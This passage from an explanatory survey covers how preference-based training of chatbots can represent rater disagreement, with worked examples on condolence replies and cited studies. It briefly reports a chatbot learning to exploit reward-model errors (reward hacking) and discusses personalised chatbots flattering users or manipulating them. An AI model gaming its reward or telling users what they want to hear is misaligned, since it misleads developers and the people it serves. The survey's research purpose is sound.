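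The researchers tested whether the spread could reveal that a dataset mixes two standards. They used comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the training data did not show which standard each rater had used. When trained on the helpfulness data alone, the bell-curve model attributed 89% of the variation in worth to the replies themselves. The figure was 77% for the harmlessness data alone and 53% for the mixture. A developer could look for a similar drop after pooling condolence ratings from two countries, though careless raters would also lower the figure.

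Fang and colleagues show that comparisons alone can't determine the means and spreads. A 70–30 vote requires the fraction inside Φ to be 0.52. Multiplying every mean and spread by ten leaves the fraction unchanged, so it fits the votes equally well. But the difference between the means becomes ten times as large, and the policy responds to that difference if the developer uses the mean as the reward.

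Their remedy is to ask about each reply separately as well, with two thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, such as "acceptable" and "good". Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the share of raters who put the reply above each threshold. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s · z₁.

Let the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" be 0 and 1. If 84% of raters find P at least acceptable and 50% find it good, P has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. If the figures for N are 47% and 28%, N has a mean of about −0.2 and a spread of about 2, and the predicted vote is 70–30 for P. The predicted vote would be the same if N's figures were 60% and 23%, which would give it a spread of only 1. The two extra questions therefore distinguish a divisive N from a mediocre one, which the comparison alone can't do.

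Fang and colleagues took the answers to these questions from existing reward models or AI judges rather than from people, so the spread their model learns partly reflects those systems, not just human disagreement. With a small Llama model trained on one set of human preferences, the ordinary soft-label reward model chose the better reply 71.7% of the time on a standard test. The majority-label version scored 75.9%, the mean-and-variance model without thresholds 73.2%, and the best version with thresholds 82.1%. The extra information from stronger models could account for much of the best version's gain.

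They also used the reward models to train a chatbot, and had a larger reward model grade its replies. The grades held up with the threshold versions, but soon fell with the majority-label reward model and the one without thresholds, because the chatbot had learned to exploit errors in the reward.

A developer who knows the spread of ratings must still decide how to use it. Both research teams suggest caution, scoring a reply by a low point in its range instead of its mean. At the 10th percentile of ratings, P scores about −0.3 and N about −2.7, so N does even worse than it does on the means. At the 90th percentile, N scores slightly higher than P. A cautious developer would therefore avoid divisive replies, including those a minority values highly.

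### Sets of reward models matched to the vote

A spread for each reply also does not record that the raters who like N are the ones who dislike P. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) preserves this information by training several reward models, each with its own consistent ranking and a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two replies, the total weight of the models that prefer the first equals the share of annotators who do. For the grief comparison, two models are enough, one with weight 0.7 that favours P and one with weight 0.3 that favours N. The developer then trains a separate policy on each reward model, so a small β no longer eliminates N.

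Finding a perfectly calibrated set of models is computationally intractable in general, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set can come close. They build it by training each new model on the existing set's remaining errors, then readjusting all the weights. On four datasets, sets of two to four models were better calibrated than any single model that always picks one side, and the gains tapered off at about six. This comparison is strict on single models, because a Bradley-Terry model with a margin of 0.847 also predicts the 70–30 split. The researchers assume, however, that the policy will almost always choose the higher-scoring reply, and the calculation for β = 0.1 supports that assumption. None of the datasets was about emotional support.

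The method needs vote shares but not the raters' identities, so an individual model may not represent any real person or group. Suppose 30 raters prefer N for the mourner, and a different 30 want the chatbot to take the side of the man whose brother sold their late father's house. Two reward models could reproduce both vote shares, one matching the majority on each question and the other matching the minority. The second would represent none of the raters, because nobody was in the minority on both questions. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and aim only for a set of models that fits the vote shares. Modelling real people or groups requires data on who cast each vote.

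They describe several ways to use the resulting policies. A chatbot could show the replies from all of them, merge those replies into one, choose the policy that fits a preference the user has stated, or pick a policy at random according to the weights. Showing every reply might suit someone who wants advice, but a mourner may not want to choose from a list of condolences.

### Asking and hedging

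A chatbot could also use a predicted split to decide when to ask what the user wants. Suppose a fitting reply is worth 1 to the mourner, an unfitting one is worth 0, and having to answer a question first subtracts 0.2. If 70% of mourners want P, guessing P is worth 0.7 on average and asking is worth 0.8. If 90% want P, guessing is better. A poorly calibrated reward model that exaggerated a 70–30 split into 98–2 would lead the chatbot to guess when it should ask. The chatbot could instead hedge, by writing something like C or by offering a memory while leaving room for the grief.

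Soft labels alone don't teach a chatbot to ask questions. In the standard procedure, the reward model scores replies during training but isn't used when the finished chatbot talks to a user. The chatbot will learn to ask questions only if they get high scores, which requires raters to have seen questions among the replies and preferred them. Raters who judge a single reply may well prefer immediate comfort, because a question helps only in the next turn. Neither Halpern and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues trained a chatbot to ask questions.

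The predicted split may also be the wrong number for this decision, because it describes raters imagining someone else's loss, and mourners may divide differently. If the split comes from raters who are all unsure rather than from two groups with firm views, a mourner who is asked may have no clear answer. Hedging is also risky, since Halpern and colleagues warn that replies that seem neutral can contain hidden bias. Response norms apply to questions too, and some people would find it cold to be asked, on the day they report a death, what kind of sympathy they want.

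## Training on the judgements of individuals and groups

A soft label for the grief comparison records that 30 raters preferred N, but not who they were or what else they preferred. Supporters of perspectivist methods want developers to keep that information. In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) argue that people label texts differently because their backgrounds, experiences and values differ, and that a single combined label leaves out minority views.

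The main argument for this position is that it could benefit users. At best, a policy trained on vote shares writes N for a random 30% of mourners. A developer who knows which raters preferred N could try to identify the mourners who resemble them, then give those mourners N and the rest P. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that users with minority preferences gain and nobody else loses. That holds only if the system correctly recognises what each user wants.

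Gârbacea also argues that conventional training serves an average user who may not exist. Suppose 70% of people side with the majority on each of three things: how to console someone, how formal a chatbot should be and how long its replies should be. If these preferences are unrelated, only 34% of people side with the majority on all three, and a chatbot that follows the majority each time gets at least one thing wrong for the other 66%. Gârbacea reports that personalised models beat ordinary ones by 15% to 30% on LaMP, a personalisation benchmark, but LaMP doesn't test emotional support.

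### Designs that keep raters apart

The most direct design gives a model one output per annotator. A shared network turns a text x into a list of numbers h(x), and a separate final layer Wᵢ turns those numbers into a prediction for annotator i:

qᵢ(c | x) = softmax( Wᵢ h(x) )_c.

Here qᵢ(c | x) is the predicted probability that annotator i would choose category c for text x, and softmax converts the layer's outputs into probabilities that add up to one. Training minimises −log qᵢ for the labels each annotator gave and skips the texts that annotator never saw. Some researchers instead train a complete model for each annotator, which takes much more computation when there are many annotators. Both methods learn only about people who labelled the training data, so neither can predict a new user's labels.

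A reward model can cover new users if it takes a description of the person as an input. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, write this as

Pr(rater i prefers P) = σ( r(x, P; uᵢ) − r(x, N; uᵢ) ),

where uᵢ is the rater's type. They sort people into types because they think few developers will have enough data to learn a separate reward for every individual.

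If the type in the grief example is the rater's group, the margin between P and N is log(63/7) = +2.20 for group A and log(7/23) = −1.19 for group B. Soft labels give a single margin of +0.85, which fits neither group. With β at 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to give either reply, a chatbot given the user's group would almost always send P to members of group A and N to members of group B.

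Training one reward model per demographic group produces the same two margins. Each group g has its own loss,

L_g = − average of log σ( r_g(x, y⁺) − r_g(x, y⁻) ),

where the average covers only votes by members of g. This is easy to build if raters have stated their demographics. But it treats everyone in a group alike, including the seven members of group B who prefer P, and neither model learns anything from the other group's votes.

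A more flexible design learns a few reward functions that everyone shares and gives each person their own weights. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, uses it in this form:

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁ v₁(x, y) + … + wᵢ_K v_K(x, y).

All raters share the functions v₁ to v_K, but each rater i has their own weights w. Training adjusts the functions and weights together to minimise the usual Bradley-Terry loss, scoring each vote with the reward of the rater who cast it. Suppose v₁ scores P three points above N, and v₂ scores N three points above P. The margin of P over N is then about +2.2 for a rater with weights of 0.87 and 0.13, and −1.2 for a rater with weights of 0.3 and 0.7.

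To add a new user, the developer keeps the shared functions fixed and estimates only that user's weights. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough. But the shared functions don't come with labels such as "comfort" or "acknowledgement", and they reflect only the differences among the original raters. If none of those raters valued, for example, a religious phrase in a condolence, there may be no set of weights that represents a user who does.

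Developers can also let groups emerge from people's answers. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, calculate a distance between every two annotators i and k,

Dᵢₖ = 1 − sim(i, k),

where sim is Cohen's kappa on the texts that both labelled. If annotators can choose several emotions, sim is instead the number of labels two people share divided by the number that either used. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, then puts annotators who are close together into the same cluster. The researchers combine the labels within each cluster, mostly by majority vote, and train one output per cluster.

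Given enough similar comparisons, this method would group the seven members of group A who prefer N with the 23 members of group B who also prefer it, which is its advantage over using demographic groups. But it requires raters to have labelled the same texts, and a rater can still be outvoted within a cluster because each cluster takes its own vote.

### What anonymous votes can't reveal

All these designs require records of which votes came from the same person or group, but developers often have only anonymous choices between two replies. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows exactly what developers cannot infer from such votes. The table applies the paper's model to four imaginary populations that each split 70–30 between P and N.

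| What the raters are like | Two different raters disagree | One rater changes their answer when asked again | Would decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers, choosing P 70% of the time | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 70 always choose P and 30 always choose N | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Members of A choose P 90% of the time, members of B 23% | 42% | 23% | 0% |
| 40 always choose P, and 60 have no preference and guess | 42% | 30% | 60% |

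A developer with anonymous votes sees only the 70–30 split and the 42% in the first column of figures. Both are the same for all four populations, so collecting a million more votes would not help tell the populations apart.

Let mᵢ be the probability that rater i chooses P minus the probability that they choose N. Saravanan and colleagues use μ and τ for the mean and variance of mᵢ across raters, and α for the share of responses that would be "no preference" if the form allowed it. The share of votes for P is (1 + μ)/2, so a 70–30 split means that μ is 0.40. That split is consistent with any α from 0 to 0.6 and, for each α, any τ from 0 to 0.84 − α.

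Asking the same people again reveals τ, because

Pr(two different raters disagree) − Pr(one rater disagrees with themselves) = τ / 2.

In the table, τ is 0, 0.84, 0.37 and 0.24. Letting raters decline to choose reveals α. Saravanan and colleagues suggest a rule based on the two numbers. If α is high, the chatbot should ask the user or hold back. If α is low, the developer should personalise when τ is high, and treat the disagreement as noise and average it out when τ is also low. They simulated questions with 512 anonymous votes each, plus up to 64 repeated votes and 64 votes with an option to decline. Only the combination of all three kinds of data reliably led to the right choice.

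Those simulations involved no real people, and the formula assumes that a rater's two answers are linked only by the rater's stable taste. Raters who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make a population of unsure people look firmly divided.

Repeated votes on one comparison also don't show which people judge similarly across many comparisons. To find that out, a developer has to link each person's answers to different questions. Shirali and colleagues show that linking each vote to one other vote by the same person is enough to estimate how much people differ, which improves on ordinary DPO.

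Rankings also link one person's judgements, since a ranking of three replies contains three comparisons. Suppose half of all raters rank the replies P, C, N and the other half rank them N, C, P, where C is the reply that acknowledges the loss and then mentions one good memory. Every pairwise vote is 50–50. The votes would also be 50–50 if the six possible rankings were equally common, but a developer who saw whole rankings would notice that nobody in the first population puts C first or last. This is why Raheja and Pochhi say that identifying types takes rankings of three or more replies. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also reports that two-way choices can mix up the signals from different subgroups, and points to three-way or richer feedback as the remedy.

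### How well the models predict people

Belay and colleagues tested clustering on 40 datasets of sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages. In 25 of them, the same few people had labelled every text or nearly every one, so each person became a separate cluster. On the remaining 15, a set of models trained on clusters beat a model trained on majority labels 11 times. It also beat a set with one model per annotator 11 times.

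For GoEmotions, the researchers grouped 82 raters into three clusters and reduced the emotions to six. They scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, on a scale from 0 to 100. The majority-label model scored 46.0, separate models for each annotator scored 46.9, and separate models for each cluster scored 60.4. But when the outputs shared one network, one of the two versions did better with individual annotators (55.5) than with clusters (50.9), so the benefit of clustering depends on the design.

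Some of the largest gains are probably weak evidence about clustering. On tweets in Nigerian Pidgin, the score rose from 23.5 with majority labels to as much as 71.8 with clusters. A program that called every tweet "negative" would score about 24, so the majority-label model seems to have learned almost nothing. The majority-label model for Mozambican Portuguese, which scored 26.5, also seems to have learned almost nothing.

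The scoring is a bigger problem for anyone interested in minority views. Belay and colleagues combined the clusters' predictions for each text by vote and compared the result with the annotators' majority label, so a model earned no credit for perfectly predicting a dissenting rater's labels. Their experiment therefore tests whether modelling clusters of annotators separately helps to predict the majority label.

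Training a separate model for each annotator can also fail to preserve their differences if the models then vote on a single label. Muscato and colleagues trained one classifier for each annotator of a hate-speech dataset and let the classifiers vote. The vote had an accuracy of 91.49% and a macro-F1 of 47.77, the same scores as a system that never labels anything as hate speech. A model they trained on soft labels reached a macro-F1 of 72.26.

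In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (October 2026), Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues examined whose ratings these methods predict well. They trained 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets in which people had rated texts for things like emotion, politeness and hate speech, then used the algorithms to predict ratings held back from training. They gave each annotator a disagreement score, which is the share of other annotators who rated a text differently, averaged over all the texts that person had rated. They also recorded how many texts each person had rated.

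The algorithms made larger errors on people who disagreed more with others. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the average squared error rose by 0.025 of the squared rating range (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a scale from 1 to 5, that adds 0.4 to the squared error. The number of texts a person had rated made no significant difference.

This result matters more here than the gains from clustering, because the main argument for perspectivist training is that it would serve minority users, and on this evidence it predicts their judgements worst. A developer who reports only average accuracy could show an improvement that comes mostly from users whom a majority label would have served well enough.

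A likely reason is that these methods fill gaps in one person's data with data from other people. This works for someone with common tastes but pulls predictions for an unusual person towards other people's ratings. It would also explain why the amount of data from each person mattered so little, since a model that relies mainly on other people's ratings gains little from more of that person's own. The finding is still odd given the earlier result that training on a person's own past annotations improved predictions about them.

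However, Lowmanstone and colleagues can't tell unusual people from careless ones. Someone who clicks at random disagrees with everybody and can't be predicted, so part of the effect must come from noise. Some of the 15 algorithms were simple averages, which are bound to do worse on unusual people, but the effect remained when the researchers excluded any one family of algorithms. The study doesn't show that unusual people would be better served by majority labels, which would fit them badly too. It covers ratings of texts, not preferences between replies to someone in distress.

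### Choosing whose judgement to follow

A system that can predict different people's judgements still has to send the mourner one reply, so if it knows nothing about the user, it must combine its predictions. Shirali and colleagues favour averaging scores across all user types. In the grief example, the average margin is 0.7 × 2.20 − 0.3 × 1.19 = 1.18, which is larger than the 0.85 from soft labels because members of group A agree with one another more than members of group B do. Averaging therefore makes N rarer than ordinary training would.

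Averaging doesn't always favour the majority. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader who score summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The short and long summaries, which a third of readers love, have the higher average scores. DPO would favour the medium one, which wins more comparisons. DPO also can't easily learn to maximise the average score. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, even if every type votes on every pair, any DPO-style loss that reliably maximises the average must discard the pairs on which types disagree. They suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the models' scores and using the result to relabel the data.

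Jury learning, which Gordon and others introduced in 2022, replaces the average of annotators' judgements with a vote. Belay and colleagues describe it as modelling every annotator, picking simulated jurors to represent different groups and predicting their joint verdict. It requires information on the annotators' gender, race, education, politics, age, parental status and religiosity. In Freedman's version, the chatbot writes several candidate replies, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman chose instant-runoff voting because adding a near-copy of a reply doesn't change the result, whereas it can under the Borda count.

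A jury is attractive because anyone can see who sits on it and dispute its make-up, but it still gives everyone the same answer. A jury with the same make-up as the rater pool chooses P for every mourner, and one drawn half from each group would give P about 57% of the vote. In a test with simulated annotators whose values were meant to be typical of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, Freedman found that the choice of jurors and voting rule could substantially change the outcome.

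Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, protect the group that does worst. They find groups with an algorithm that alternates between matching the preference data to several reward models and refitting each model to its share of the data. Then they train the policy to

maximise: the smallest, over groups u, of [ average of r_u(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) ].

They also prove that training on a single reward leaves a group worse off by at least an amount proportional to ε(1 − η)/β², where η is the group's share of the feedback and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. This minimum loss is greatest for small groups with unusual preferences. In an experiment with film reviews, most of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones. A model trained on the pooled feedback learned to be positive and ignored length.

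Shirali and colleagues object that the votes don't determine who is worst off. Adding a constant to all of one group's scores leaves the predicted votes unchanged, but it can change which group counts as worst off. For example, without the KL penalty, if each group's less preferred reply scores zero, group A scores P at 2.20, group B scores N at 1.19, and the rule sends P 35% of the time. Centring each group's two scores on zero raises that to 50%. Adding ten points to both of group B's scores makes group A always worse off, so everyone gets P.

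A developer could give the zero a meaning by asking raters whether each reply is acceptable, as Fang and colleagues proposed for a different purpose. This works only if both groups mean the same thing by "acceptable", and raters from one culture may use the word more generously than raters from another. The rule also gives a group of three people as much weight as a group of 70, so the result depends on how the developer divides the raters into groups.

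Averages, juries and the worst-off rule all produce one policy for everybody, whereas personalisation uses weights that reflect the mourner's own preferences. Ten comparisons may be enough to estimate these weights, but a newly bereaved person shouldn't have to rank ten condolence messages. The developer could collect the comparisons earlier or infer the weights from past conversations. But Gârbacea warns that a person's preferences change with the task and their emotional state, so someone who likes brisk, cheerful answers about recipes may not want that tone when grieving.

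Asking users what kind of comfort they want can be simpler than inferring it. A user could state in the settings, long before a bereavement, whether they usually want a chatbot to stay with a painful subject or help them look past it. This would be more useful than asking their nationality, since more than a third of the Americans in the card study chose a mournful card at least once. The chatbot could instead offer both kinds of comfort, and the user's choice would give the developer a judgement from someone who is actually grieving, which outside raters can't provide.

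### Stereotypes, small groups, privacy and flattery

The easiest way to take a user's perspective into account is to tell a language model where the user comes from. Critics worry that the model will answer with a stereotype, and *From Anger to Joy* (Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues, 2025) found good evidence of this. The researchers used ISEAR, an international survey in which people had described events that made them feel joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, guilt or shame. They had four language models play people of 110 nationalities and name the main emotion they would feel in each event. For a big fight with one's parents, one model answered "anger" as an American and "sadness" as a Zambian.

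The models gave shame more often to people from Asia and the Pacific, and fear and joy more often to people from Africa. A Llama model playing a Chinese person who had argued with a spouse about their new house chose shame, and cited Confucian values when asked to explain. The researchers also compared the models' answers with the emotions reported by respondents from 16 countries. Depending on the country, the answers matched 85% to 98% of the time for joy and 75% to 95% for sadness. The range was 33% (Sweden) to 66% (Malawi) for anger and 20% (Australia and the United States) to 65% (Malawi) for shame. Adding the person's gender improved the results mainly for emotions that fit a gender stereotype, such as anger in men.

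Those figures don't show whether the nationality in the prompt helped or hurt. Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, come closer to an answer by varying the writer's country and the interpreter's country separately. They had six models interpret 350 ISEAR descriptions from each of 15 countries, reading every description as a person from each of the 15.

GPT-4o's accuracy depended far more on the writer's country than on the nationality it was told to play. It ranged from 62% for descriptions by Chinese writers to 80% for those by Austrians and Malawians, but only from 72% to 75% across the nationalities it played. Playing a Chinese person raised its accuracy on Chinese descriptions to 67%, but across all 15 countries it was right 74% of the time when the two nationalities matched, the same as its overall average. The descriptions date from the 1990s and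 many are translations into English, which may have made the Chinese ones harder. Still, developers can expect little improvement in emotion recognition from adding "answer as a German would" to a prompt.

Perspectivists can reply that this is a criticism of role-play. A reward model trained on Germans' votes learns from their actual choices, and one with personal weights doesn't need anybody's nationality. The reply is weaker for demographic group models, which measure the average German instead of imagining one but still apply that average to each person. Turdubaeva and Lee instead conclude that designers should help users state their culture, because a model can't identify it without being told.

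Preferences are harder to estimate precisely in small groups. Group B's margin of −1.19 comes from 30 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.0 to −0.3. If the group had only ten people, split eight to two for N, the interval would include zero, and the developer couldn't be sure that the group preferred N. In real data, the number of labels per annotator can also vary widely. In the Nigerian Pidgin tweets, one of 11 annotators supplied 46% of the labels and another less than 4%. GoEmotions raters labelled between three and 4,800 comments each, according to Belay and colleagues.

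Sharing information between people reduces this problem, which is why clusters and shared reward functions are attractive. Data quantity also had no significant effect in the October study, which is mildly reassuring. But sharing is probably why predictions for unusual people shift towards the majority. The more a developer shares, the steadier the estimates for a small group become, but the less they resemble that group.

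Personalisation also requires a record of what comforts each user, in effect a record of their losses and weaknesses. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that people who withhold their ratings are unlikely to get much worse predictions. But they note that their data are correlational, and they didn't test this by removing anyone's ratings. Developers can limit what they keep. Clustering needs only anonymous identifiers, and the correction to DPO needs only pairs of votes by the same person, not a lasting profile. Jury learning uses far more personal information, including religion and politics.

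The remaining objection is that a chatbot that learns what users like will tell them what they want to hear. Gârbacea lists filter bubbles, psychological manipulation and locking in a person's current values among the risks. If the man whose brother sold their late father's house prefers replies that call the sale a betrayal, his personal reward model will score those replies highly, and each conversation may make a reconciliation less likely.

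Gârbacea proposes bounded personalisation, in which some standards hold for everyone and the system adapts only within them. A developer could let users choose between P and N but not let their preferences affect whether the chatbot mentions a helpline, or whether it endorses accusations against a relative it has never heard from. A fixed standard seems right for the helpline but is harder to defend for the accusations, because it would impose on every user one answer to the disputed question of whether a friend should take your side.

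## What each approach does for minority users

Suppose 100 mourners write to the chatbot and split between P and N exactly as the 100 raters did. A mourner counts as satisfied if the chatbot sends the reply they prefer. This measure is crude because it ignores how much people mind getting the other reply, but it lets us compare the training methods.

### How many mourners get the reply they prefer

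| What the chatbot sends | Group A | Group B | Everyone | Mourners who prefer N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always P | 90% | 23% | 70% | 0% |
| P 70% of the time | 66% | 39% | 58% | 30% |
| P half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| P to group A, N to group B | 90% | 77% | 86% | 77% |

Training on majority labels leads to "always P", and in practice, training on soft labels with a small β does too. This policy satisfies only the 63 members of group A and seven members of group B who prefer P, but no other single policy satisfies as many people.

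A chatbot that sends P 70% of the time reproduces the split in the raters' vote, as soft labels can when β is 1. A member of group A has a 66% chance of getting the reply they prefer (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). Compared with "always P", group B gains 16 percentage points but group A loses 24. Because the chatbot picks who receives N at random, on average 21 of the 30 mourners who receive it would have preferred P.

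If the chatbot sends P with probability q, it satisfies a share 0.1 + 0.8q of group A and 0.77 − 0.53q of group B. Both shares are 50% when q is one half. A higher q leaves group B below 50%, and a lower q leaves group A below 50%, so sending P half the time best protects the worse-off group. However, it satisfies 20 fewer people than "always P".

Matching the reply to the group satisfies 63 people in group A and 23 in group B. The other 14, seven in each group, disagree with most of their group. A system that predicted each mourner's own preference could satisfy more people only if it was right more than 86% of the time.

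The chatbot may also have to guess which group a mourner belongs to. If it guesses wrongly with probability e in both groups, the share of satisfied mourners is

0.86(1 − e) + 0.14e = 0.86 − 0.72e.

Matching satisfies more people overall than the 70% satisfied by "always P" only if the error rate e is below about 22%. At that error rate the two policies satisfy equally many people, but matching satisfies 72% of group A and 65% of group B, compared with 90% and 23% under "always P". Group B gains from matching even when the guesses are poor. The share of group A that is satisfied falls as the error rate rises.

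The errors may not be equally common in both groups. If the chatbot misjudges a share e_A of group A and e_B of group B, matching beats "always P" overall when

3.5 e_A + e_B < 1.

Mistakes about group A affect the total more because the group is larger and more united. A chatbot that misjudges 10% of group A can misjudge up to 65% of group B and still produce a net gain. One that misjudges 29% of group A can't produce a net gain even if it judges everyone in group B correctly. A developer who cares only about the total would therefore send N only on strong evidence that a mourner belongs to group B, and many members of group B would keep receiving P.

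Matching also helps only if the groups prefer different replies, and most Germans and Americans who imagined receiving sympathy cards chose the same kind.

### Measuring benefit and harm

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measure what a person gains or loses compared with a random choice between two replies. For P and N, this becomes

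benefit to a group = m · ( Pr(P) − ½ ),

where m is the group's margin between P and N, which is +2.20 for group A and −1.19 for group B.

| What the chatbot sends | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always P | +1.10 | −0.59 | +0.59 |
| P 70% of the time | +0.44 | −0.24 | +0.24 |
| P half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P to group A, N to group B | +1.10 | +0.59 | +0.95 |

By this measure, "always P" leaves group B worse off than a coin toss would. "Half and half" is a coin toss, so it protects group B from harm but benefits neither group.

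Wojtowicz and colleagues also derive policies that maximise the average benefit while limiting how much any person or group may lose. If the developer lets group B lose at most 0.2, the best single policy sends P about 67% of the time. If group B may lose nothing, it sends P half the time. The drawback is that m comes from votes, so group A's larger margin shows that its members agree more, not that they care more.

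A rule that averages the strength of people's preferences also gives them a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that two simpler rules don't. One is a separate vote on each question, which gives "always P". The other, called random dictatorship, follows one randomly chosen person's wishes and so sends P 70% of the time.

A developer who doesn't want to choose between the average and the worst-off can use a formula that covers both. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, add up people's benefits as

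J = Σ wᵢ h(Uᵢ), with h(u) = u^ρ / ρ.

Here wᵢ is the weight given to person i, Uᵢ is how well the system serves that person, and ρ sets how much priority goes to people it serves badly. At ρ = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted average. If we apply it to the two groups' satisfaction rates and weight each group by its size, the highest-scoring policy is "always P" at ρ = 1, P 97% of the time at ρ = 0 (where h becomes a logarithm), and P 58% of the time at ρ = −5. As ρ falls further, P's share approaches 50%.

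Ding and colleagues built the formula for a different purpose, which was to decide whose real judgements a developer should collect when an AI system supplies most of the preference labels. Such a system predicts some people's preferences less accurately than others'. They prove that maximising average accuracy can leave one group with very inaccurate labels, even when the budget could have met every group's minimum needs. They therefore track accuracy separately for the whole population on average, the worst-served 10% of people and a designated group.

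The experiments replaced a fifth of the AI labels with true ones, giving priority to the designated group and to badly served people. Policies trained only on true labels predicted preferences better than policies trained only on AI labels, and policies trained on the mix closed 75% to 86% of the average gap. But the people were synthetic personas, and the designated group was a random tenth of them, so the experiments don't show how well the method finds real users with unusual views of grief.

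### Emotional awareness as judged by different groups

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on people's judgements and varied both who the raters were and how the training data represented their disagreements. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot replies on emotional awareness, toxicity, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias, using a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 replies, with about three raters per reply.

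The researchers told raters that emotional awareness meant correctly identifying and considering the user's emotions, but probably few of the conversations were like one with a bereaved person, because the prompts were about gender and came from collections used to test for harmful or biased answers. One was a question about why Australian women are so aggressive. An uncensored model answered the prompts, and was sometimes instructed to reply as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

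Raters disagreed on 85.3% of the items, counting any difference on the five-point scale, even between "agree" and "strongly agree". If half of all people would give a reply the same rating, three random raters would all give that rating only 12.5% of the time. The 85.3% figure therefore shows that identical ratings are rare, but it does not establish that people are deeply divided.

Some of the variation was associated with raters' demographics. With the other characteristics held constant, the odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 1.44 times as high for Black raters as for White raters, and 1.27 times as high for conservatives as for liberals. If a White rater had a 50% chance of agreeing that a reply was emotionally aware, a comparable Black rater would have a 59% chance. The abstract overstates this difference by presenting the odds ratio of 1.44 as ratings 44% higher.

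The odds ratio for Germans compared with Americans was 1.08, which was not statistically significant. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.93 to 1.25, so a modest difference remains possible. German participants read machine-translated replies that a native speaker had checked, so the comparison mixes nationality with language. The comparison is also weak evidence about consolation, where the card studies did find a difference.

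As with individual raters, one group may give higher ratings than another but still rank the replies in the same order. A model trained on preference pairs would then learn the same thing from either group.

Ali and colleagues tested whether the groups' ratings produced different models. They used DPO to tune seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on feedback from one group at a time, keeping the number of ratings equal between the groups they compared. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then scored each new reply 1 if it was emotionally aware and 0 if it wasn't. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than models tuned on conservatives', and models tuned on White raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models tuned on Black raters'. Each gap amounts to about five more emotionally aware replies in every hundred. Models tuned on women's ratings of toxicity scored 0.035 lower on toxicity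 than models tuned on men's.

This is good evidence that the choice of raters can change a model's affective behaviour, but poor evidence that White or liberal raters produce more emotionally aware models, because emotional awareness was judged by GPT-4o mini's standard. If that standard is closer to the one White raters use, GPT-4o mini would give a model lower scores for learning what Black raters value. Two human experts checked 50 replies and agreed with GPT-4o mini 85% of the time, but two people can't represent the groups being compared.

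Black and conservative participants never rated the tuned models, so the study can't show whether Black users preferred a model tuned on Black raters' feedback to the alternatives. A developer would need to know this before building such a model. The researchers also didn't compare models tuned on German feedback with models tuned on American feedback.

Another result casts doubt on what the emotional-awareness score measures. Tuning on emotional-awareness ratings raised the score by 0.083, while tuning only on toxicity ratings raised it by 0.068. The difference was not significant, so the judge may have given higher scores for general politeness.

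### Five ways of handling disagreement

Ali and colleagues then kept the same raters but changed how their ratings entered the training data. The last column shows how much toxicity fell compared with the untuned models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Labels available for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | 1,761 | −0.229 |
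| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous items only | about 260 | −0.039 |

The 260 is an estimate from the 85.3% disagreement rate, because the paper doesn't say how many training pairs each method produced. But the sets clearly differed in size. Keeping every rating supplied about three times as many labels as majority voting, and requiring unanimity removed most of the data. Some or all of the difference between those methods could come from the amount of training data.

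Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. But averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, with no more labels than majority voting, even though an average doesn't record whether people disagreed.

Averaging gives dissenters some influence. Ratings of 1, 1 and 5 average to 2 after rounding, whereas a majority vote gives 1. Majority voting also works badly with three raters and five options, because all three raters can give different answers, and the researchers broke those ties at random. That may be why it did hardly better than using a single rater's answer.

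This comparison measured only toxicity, so it doesn't show which method makes replies more emotionally aware or serves minority users better. Lower toxicity may also suit one group's standard better than another's, since men in the study rated the same replies as less toxic than women did.

### Majority, soft and individual labels in Arabic

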